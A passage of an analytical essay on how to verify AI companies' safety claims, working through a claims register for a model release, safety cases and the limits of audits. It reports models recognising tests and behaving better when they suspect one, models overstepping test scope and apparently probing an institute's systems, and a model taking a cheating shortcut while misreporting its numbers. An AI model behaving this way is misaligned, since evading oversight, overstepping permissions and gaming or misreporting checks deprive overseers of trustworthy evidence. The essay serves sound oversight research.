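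| 3 | 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more for test awareness | Measurement | Readouts of internal activity and the judge's scores | Internal records | A recount gives a different share | Missing | Missing |
| 4 | No biology report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Measurement | Graders' scores | Internal records | One score above 3 | Missing | Missing |
| 5 | Mythos 5.2 is "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" | Judgement | One AI-research test, a questionnaire and an interview | Privileged model access and internal records | Missing | 23 September 2026 | METR, as an organisation |
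| 6 | Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's | Description of a current control | Missing | Ordinary access to both models | Missing | 9 November 2026 | Missing |
| 7 | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Judgement | The August risk report and later tests | Internal records, which still leave it open | Missing | 9 November 2026 | Missing |

A reader can tell from the wording of claims 1 to 4 what findings would refute them, so Anthropic didn't have to state those findings. For the other three claims, somebody has to decide what would count against them.

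The claim about safeguards would be fairly easy to make checkable. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, which could mean that the filters raise fewer false alarms or that they miss more attacks. Anthropic could run the same attacks on Fable 5.2 and the model it was compared with, and say in advance how many extra successes against Fable 5.2 would show that its safeguards were weaker.

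The disclosure needs to state the number of scenarios behind the sandbox rate. If Anthropic ran 1,000 for each model, the 95% margin of error on the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would be about 1.5 percentage points, far more than the observed difference of 0.2. The improvement over Mythos 5 would be clear even with 100 scenarios per model.

The date on METR's claim shows that METR made its observations almost seven weeks before the release. METR tested a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", so the register should name that version and list what Anthropic changed afterwards. Readers would also want to know that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

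The column for the responsible person is nearly empty. Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer approve its risk reports, but a reader of the register can't tell who would have to correct the 3.1% figure if it were wrong.

### From 3.1% to "low"

Suppose an auditor confirms the sandbox rate exactly. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe, somebody would also have to know how many tasks the model does in a year ($N$), the share in which it oversteps its permissions ($r$), the share of those cases that safeguards fail to stop ($s$), and the chance that one such case leads to a catastrophe ($h$). The expected number of catastrophes a year is then

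$$N \times r \times s \times h.$$

With 10 million tasks a year, a rate of 3.1%, and safeguards that miss 1% of cases, the model would overstep without being stopped 3,100 times a year. If $h$ is one in a billion, that means about one catastrophe every 320,000 years. If $h$ is one in 100,000, it's about one every 32 years. Almost nobody would call the second risk low, even though the measured rate is the same in both cases.

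All of these numbers are invented except the 3.1%, which doesn't directly apply to ordinary work because Anthropic had weakened the sandbox. The rate in normal use might be much lower.

There is very little evidence about $h$. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without its cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. None led to a catastrophe, but by the formula for zero successes, nine cases are consistent with $h$ as high as 28%. Showing that $h$ is below one in a million would take about 3 million independent cases without a catastrophe, and nobody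 should create those cases deliberately.

### Whether the test measures the danger

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats validity as a property of the claim that someone bases on a test, so the same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one. A correct count is enough to support "Mythos 5.2 overstepped in 3.1% of these scenarios", but "Mythos 5.2 rarely oversteps its permissions" needs much more evidence.

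The framework borrows five kinds of validity from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. The table applies them to the broader claim.

| Kind of validity | Question about the sandbox test | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the scenarios cover the main ways the model could overstep? | A list of those ways, with the number of scenarios for each |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with a more direct measure? | The rate of overstepping in logs of real work |
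| Construct | Does a low score reflect restraint, or did the model miss the credentials or recognise the test? | Transcripts in which it found the credentials and left them alone |
| External | Would the rate hold for longer tasks, other tools and other users? | The same test under those conditions |
| Consequential | What happens once people rely on the score? | A check on whether the company trained the model on similar scenarios |

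An accurate result can still be useless for the reader's purpose. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cybersecurity test that an accidental misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. A score of zero would have been correct but would not have measured the model's hacking ability. It was more revealing that the model persisted, writing and running code on an outside service, apparently to get into the institute's testing systems, and setting off a security alert.

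The biology results for Mythos 5.2 raise a different problem because they are mixed. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But the reports' feasibility scores were still poor, and Anthropic found that the model often exaggerated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

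An auditor could confirm all of this and still not know which result should decide the matter. The participants' statements are also opinions about what they could have done, whereas an uplift study with a comparison group would measure it. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its higher biological threshold, which covers help with new kinds of weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

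Anthropic had come closer to an answer two months earlier. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered "disqualifying" for this threshold in Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic listed those weaknesses with a test for each, and stated how many a model would have to overcome, it would have specified a finding that would refute its biological judgement.

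As in drug trials, true results can also mislead if the company leaves out the unfavourable ones. Anthropic publishes some unfavourable results. For example, it reported that when it compared models as agents, without the extra safeguards it uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often. But that doesn't show that it published everything. A company could number its tests when it plans them and keep the numbers in the register, so that readers who saw only tests 17 and 19 would know to ask about test 18.

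### When the model recognises the test

Models increasingly notice when somebody is testing them. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of an earlier model, cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. This happened most in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as those about resisting shutdown.

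The evidence is stronger for Mythos 5.2. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 43%, which counts only transcripts where the suspicion seemed to affect what the model did. Anthropic's measure was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5, so awareness seems to be rising.

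It is easy to see how this could undermine the sandbox result. Suppose the model treats a share $q$ of scenarios as tests, oversteps at rate $a$ in those, and oversteps at rate $b$ in the rest. Then

$$0.031 = qa + (1-q)b.$$

In the worst case, the model never oversteps when it thinks it is in a test, so $a$ is zero. If $q$ is 43%, $b$ is 5.4%. If $q$ is 96%, $b$ is 78%. There is no evidence that the real rate is near 78%, and both values of $q$ come from other tests. But the 3.1% is compatible with both a model that nearly always behaves well and one that misbehaves whenever it thinks the situation is real.

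The error could also go the other way, because a model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own cybersecurity tests, the models had been told they were in a simulation. So the direction of the effect matters as much as its size, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an outside experiment that tried to measure the effect. Peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

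The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The model was told about the test, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model works this out itself, and the added line may have acted as a hint to behave well. Still, the fall was large enough that a company relying on behavioural tests should repeat the experiment on more tasks. Anthropic could also report its sandbox rate separately for transcripts with and without signs of awareness. The two groups might differ in other ways, but readers would learn whether the model behaved much better when it suspected a test.

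Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on most of peralice's other tasks that the person checking its work nearly mistook the few runs marked as cheating for errors by the automated grader. A closer look showed that the numbers the model described in its solutions didn't match the ones in its code.

### How a safety case shows the missing steps

A *safety case* is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have had to write them for decades. The writer starts with the conclusion, called the top claim, and breaks it into sub-claims until evidence directly supports each one. The writer must also state the assumptions and list the *defeaters*, which are doubts that would invalidate a step in the argument if they proved correct.

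A short disclosure for Mythos 5.2 might make the top-level claim that, until 9 February 2027, approved organisations can use the model with only a low risk that it oversteps its permissions and contributes to a catastrophe. That claim would need at least three sub-claims.

- The model rarely oversteps. The evidence is the 3.1% sandbox rate (claim 2), on the assumption that the model behaves in real work as it did in the test. The high share of audits in which it seemed to recognise a test (claim 3) is a reason to doubt that assumption. A much higher rate when the model doesn't suspect a test would defeat the sub-claim.
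- If it oversteps, somebody stops it before it does serious harm. The register contains no evidence for this. The assumption would be that the company's monitors cover every route the model can use. A serious case that an outsider discovered before the company did would defeat it.
- A case that nobody stops is very unlikely to end in catastrophe. The register contains no evidence for this either, and METR's view that the model is substantially more capable than its predecessor (claim 5) makes it somewhat harder to believe. A test in which the model disrupted a realistic copy of a power grid would be a serious defeater.

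Two of the three steps have no support in the register, and confirming the seven claims more carefully wouldn't add any. The claims about the biology reports and Fable's filters are relevant to misuse by people, so they don't support this argument.

Anthropic covers the missing steps in its August risk report, which has eight numbered claims about misalignment and a long appendix on monitoring. Its argument is close to a safety case. If a model had severe misalignment that was both hidden and present in nearly everything it did, Anthropic thought its protections were only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The reassurance therefore depends mostly on a separate claim that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

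Four sub-claims support that one. Anthropic judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" based on the training it actually used, and "unlikely" based on its tests of the models' alignment. Four moderate reasons can together make a strong case, but only if they are fairly independent.

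Suppose a reader starts out thinking that there is a 10% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 9. If each of four independent pieces of evidence makes it three times less likely, the odds fall to

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{729},$$

or about 0.14%. If all four are really the same piece of evidence in different forms, the odds fall only to 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A model that can recognise tests could weaken both the alignment tests and the lessons from earlier models, since Anthropic presumably learned much of what it knows about those models from tests too. The company lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes as one of the limitations of its argument.

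In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial version of an argument about the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and other models then in use. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were only describing the level of risk they thought existed, not arguing that the company had reached a specific level set beforehand. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the risk is low enough, which is what a reader most wants to know.

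### The case against relying on verification

The harshest criticism of verifiable claims is that they can make readers trust a company more than they should. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, start from the same problem as earlier supporters of verification. AI companies are in a race, and responsible development takes time and money, so they may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems work or overstate their commitment to responsible principles. Companies also give outsiders little of the access they would need to catch this, commonly citing trade secrets, privacy and security.

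Paris and colleagues argue that the existing technical verification processes, which are meant to solve this problem, rest on fallacies that both create loopholes for dishonest developers to exploit and lead people to trust the processes too much. They still support verification, but want the field to become more nuanced, draw on more disciplines, and use non-technical processes as well as technical ones.

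A dishonest company could exploit the sandbox test by training its model on similar scenarios until the rate fell close to zero, while the model's behaviour elsewhere stayed the same. An auditor would confirm the rate, and the company could then advertise "independently verified sandbox safety". A customer might reasonably conclude that somebody had checked whether the model was safe, and so be less suspicious than they would have been without the audit.

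A narrow check can mislead readers when the advertisement makes a broader claim. But readers may not be better off without the check, because the company could then have made up the rate too. The effect depends largely on what readers infer from a confirmed claim, so the auditor has to state what they did not examine, in words that a customer will notice.

Even honest companies may disclose whatever is easiest to measure and gradually stop thinking about the rest. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* describes a similar problem among businesses that use AI to set prices or decide who qualifies for a service. Software that explains an AI system's decisions can produce outputs that satisfy regulators without changing the decisions, and directors then mistake polished dashboards for accountability.

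Medical AI provides some evidence that companies neglect the harder measurements. *The Open Box Fallacy* (2026), a draft paper, cites a review of documents for FDA-approved AI medical devices. Only 9.0% of the documents contained a prospective study of how the device performed after it went on sale. Such a study takes much longer than a test before approval, but it is the one that would show whether the device works on ordinary patients.

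### What a better disclosure would add

Required fields could make California's transparency reports more precise. They could also reduce this problem if they covered a fixed list of dangers, including those that companies can't measure well. The personal blog ai.rud.is (2026) points out that offensive cybersecurity had no chapter, rating or threshold of its own in Anthropic's August risk report, although it influenced more of the changes in that report than any other subject. Anthropic publishes cybersecurity test results in its system cards, but the risk report has no overall judgement of cybersecurity risk beside its judgements on misalignment and biology.

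*The Open Box Fallacy* proposes that model cards and regulatory disclosures include a "verification coverage" score with six components and a "minimum-composition rule", which presumably means that the overall score can't be better than the weakest component. Under that rule, a very thorough sandbox test in the small safety case for Mythos 5.2 couldn't make up for missing evidence about monitoring.

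Companies should also record who disagreed. An internal team and a team from METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot, and Anthropic published both reviews. Both teams endorsed the pilot's risk estimate but doubted parts of its argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. Publishing these disagreements is more informative than issuing a report with no visible dissent, because readers learn which steps well-informed people found weakest.

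Disagreement can also show that the same facts support more than one conclusion. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's decision on biology and tentatively accepted its "low" rating for misalignment, but objected to its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The threshold is a factor of 2, so a small difference in how someone weighs the evidence can change the conclusion.

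Dated forecasts would help readers judge the people who make these decisions. A company can't wait for a catastrophe to test its estimate, but it can forecast smaller events, such as whether it will discover another case of unauthorised access by 1 June. If it gives 40 independent events a 10% chance each, about four should happen. The chance of nine or more happening would be under 2% if the forecasts were right, so that result would suggest they were too low.

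Finally, the company should still write an explanation in ordinary prose, because a table can't show how its claims fit together. Each step in the explanation would refer to a numbered claim. The company with the virology test might write about the danger of losing control of its model:

> We believe there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that version 3.4 escapes our control and contributes to a catastrophe in the next year. The model rarely oversteps its permissions (claim 2: 31 of 1,000 test scenarios). When it does, our monitors usually notice within an hour (claim 8: 188 of 200 staged attempts). We reviewed all 412 cases logged in real use and found none in which it could have caused mass harm (claim 9). Claim 2 is the weakest, because the model showed signs of recognising 400 of the scenarios as tests (claim 3). We did not measure how that changed its behaviour. Two of our nine reviewers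 think the risk is higher than we estimate, and we print their reasons in full. We think there is a 10% chance that by 1 June we will find a case in which the model enters an outside organisation's systems. If we find two, we will withdraw our 1 in 10,000 estimate. Our chief executive decided on 3 July that the remaining risk was acceptable.

An auditor could check every count in this passage, and anyone could check in June whether the company had withdrawn its estimate after reporting two cases. A critic could also challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out that the 12 staged attempts the monitors missed might all have been of the most dangerous kind, or that the 412 logged cases don't include any the monitors failed to log.

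Disclosures with these additions still require trust. Somebody has to choose which dangers a disclosure must cover, and the list will omit any that nobody has thought of. The company picks its own reviewers unless the law requires otherwise, and staff may keep quiet if they expect to be named beside their objections. A company could also build a good record by forecasting dozens of easy events, and even an honest record of forecasting small incidents is weak evidence of how well it would judge a catastrophe it has never seen.

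The estimate of 1 in 10,000 is still a judgement. Claims 2, 8 and 9 make it more believable, but it can't be calculated from them, and another team with the same evidence might have written 1 in 1,000. The company has at least said what it means by "low", so the two teams would know they disagreed.

Whether the risk is acceptable is another kind of judgement. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. Someone who accepts every figure in the passage might think the risk worth taking if the model is likely to save more lives than that by speeding up medical research. Someone else might reply that a chief executive has no right to take that chance with other people's lives, whatever the benefits. An audit of the company's records could not show which of them is right.
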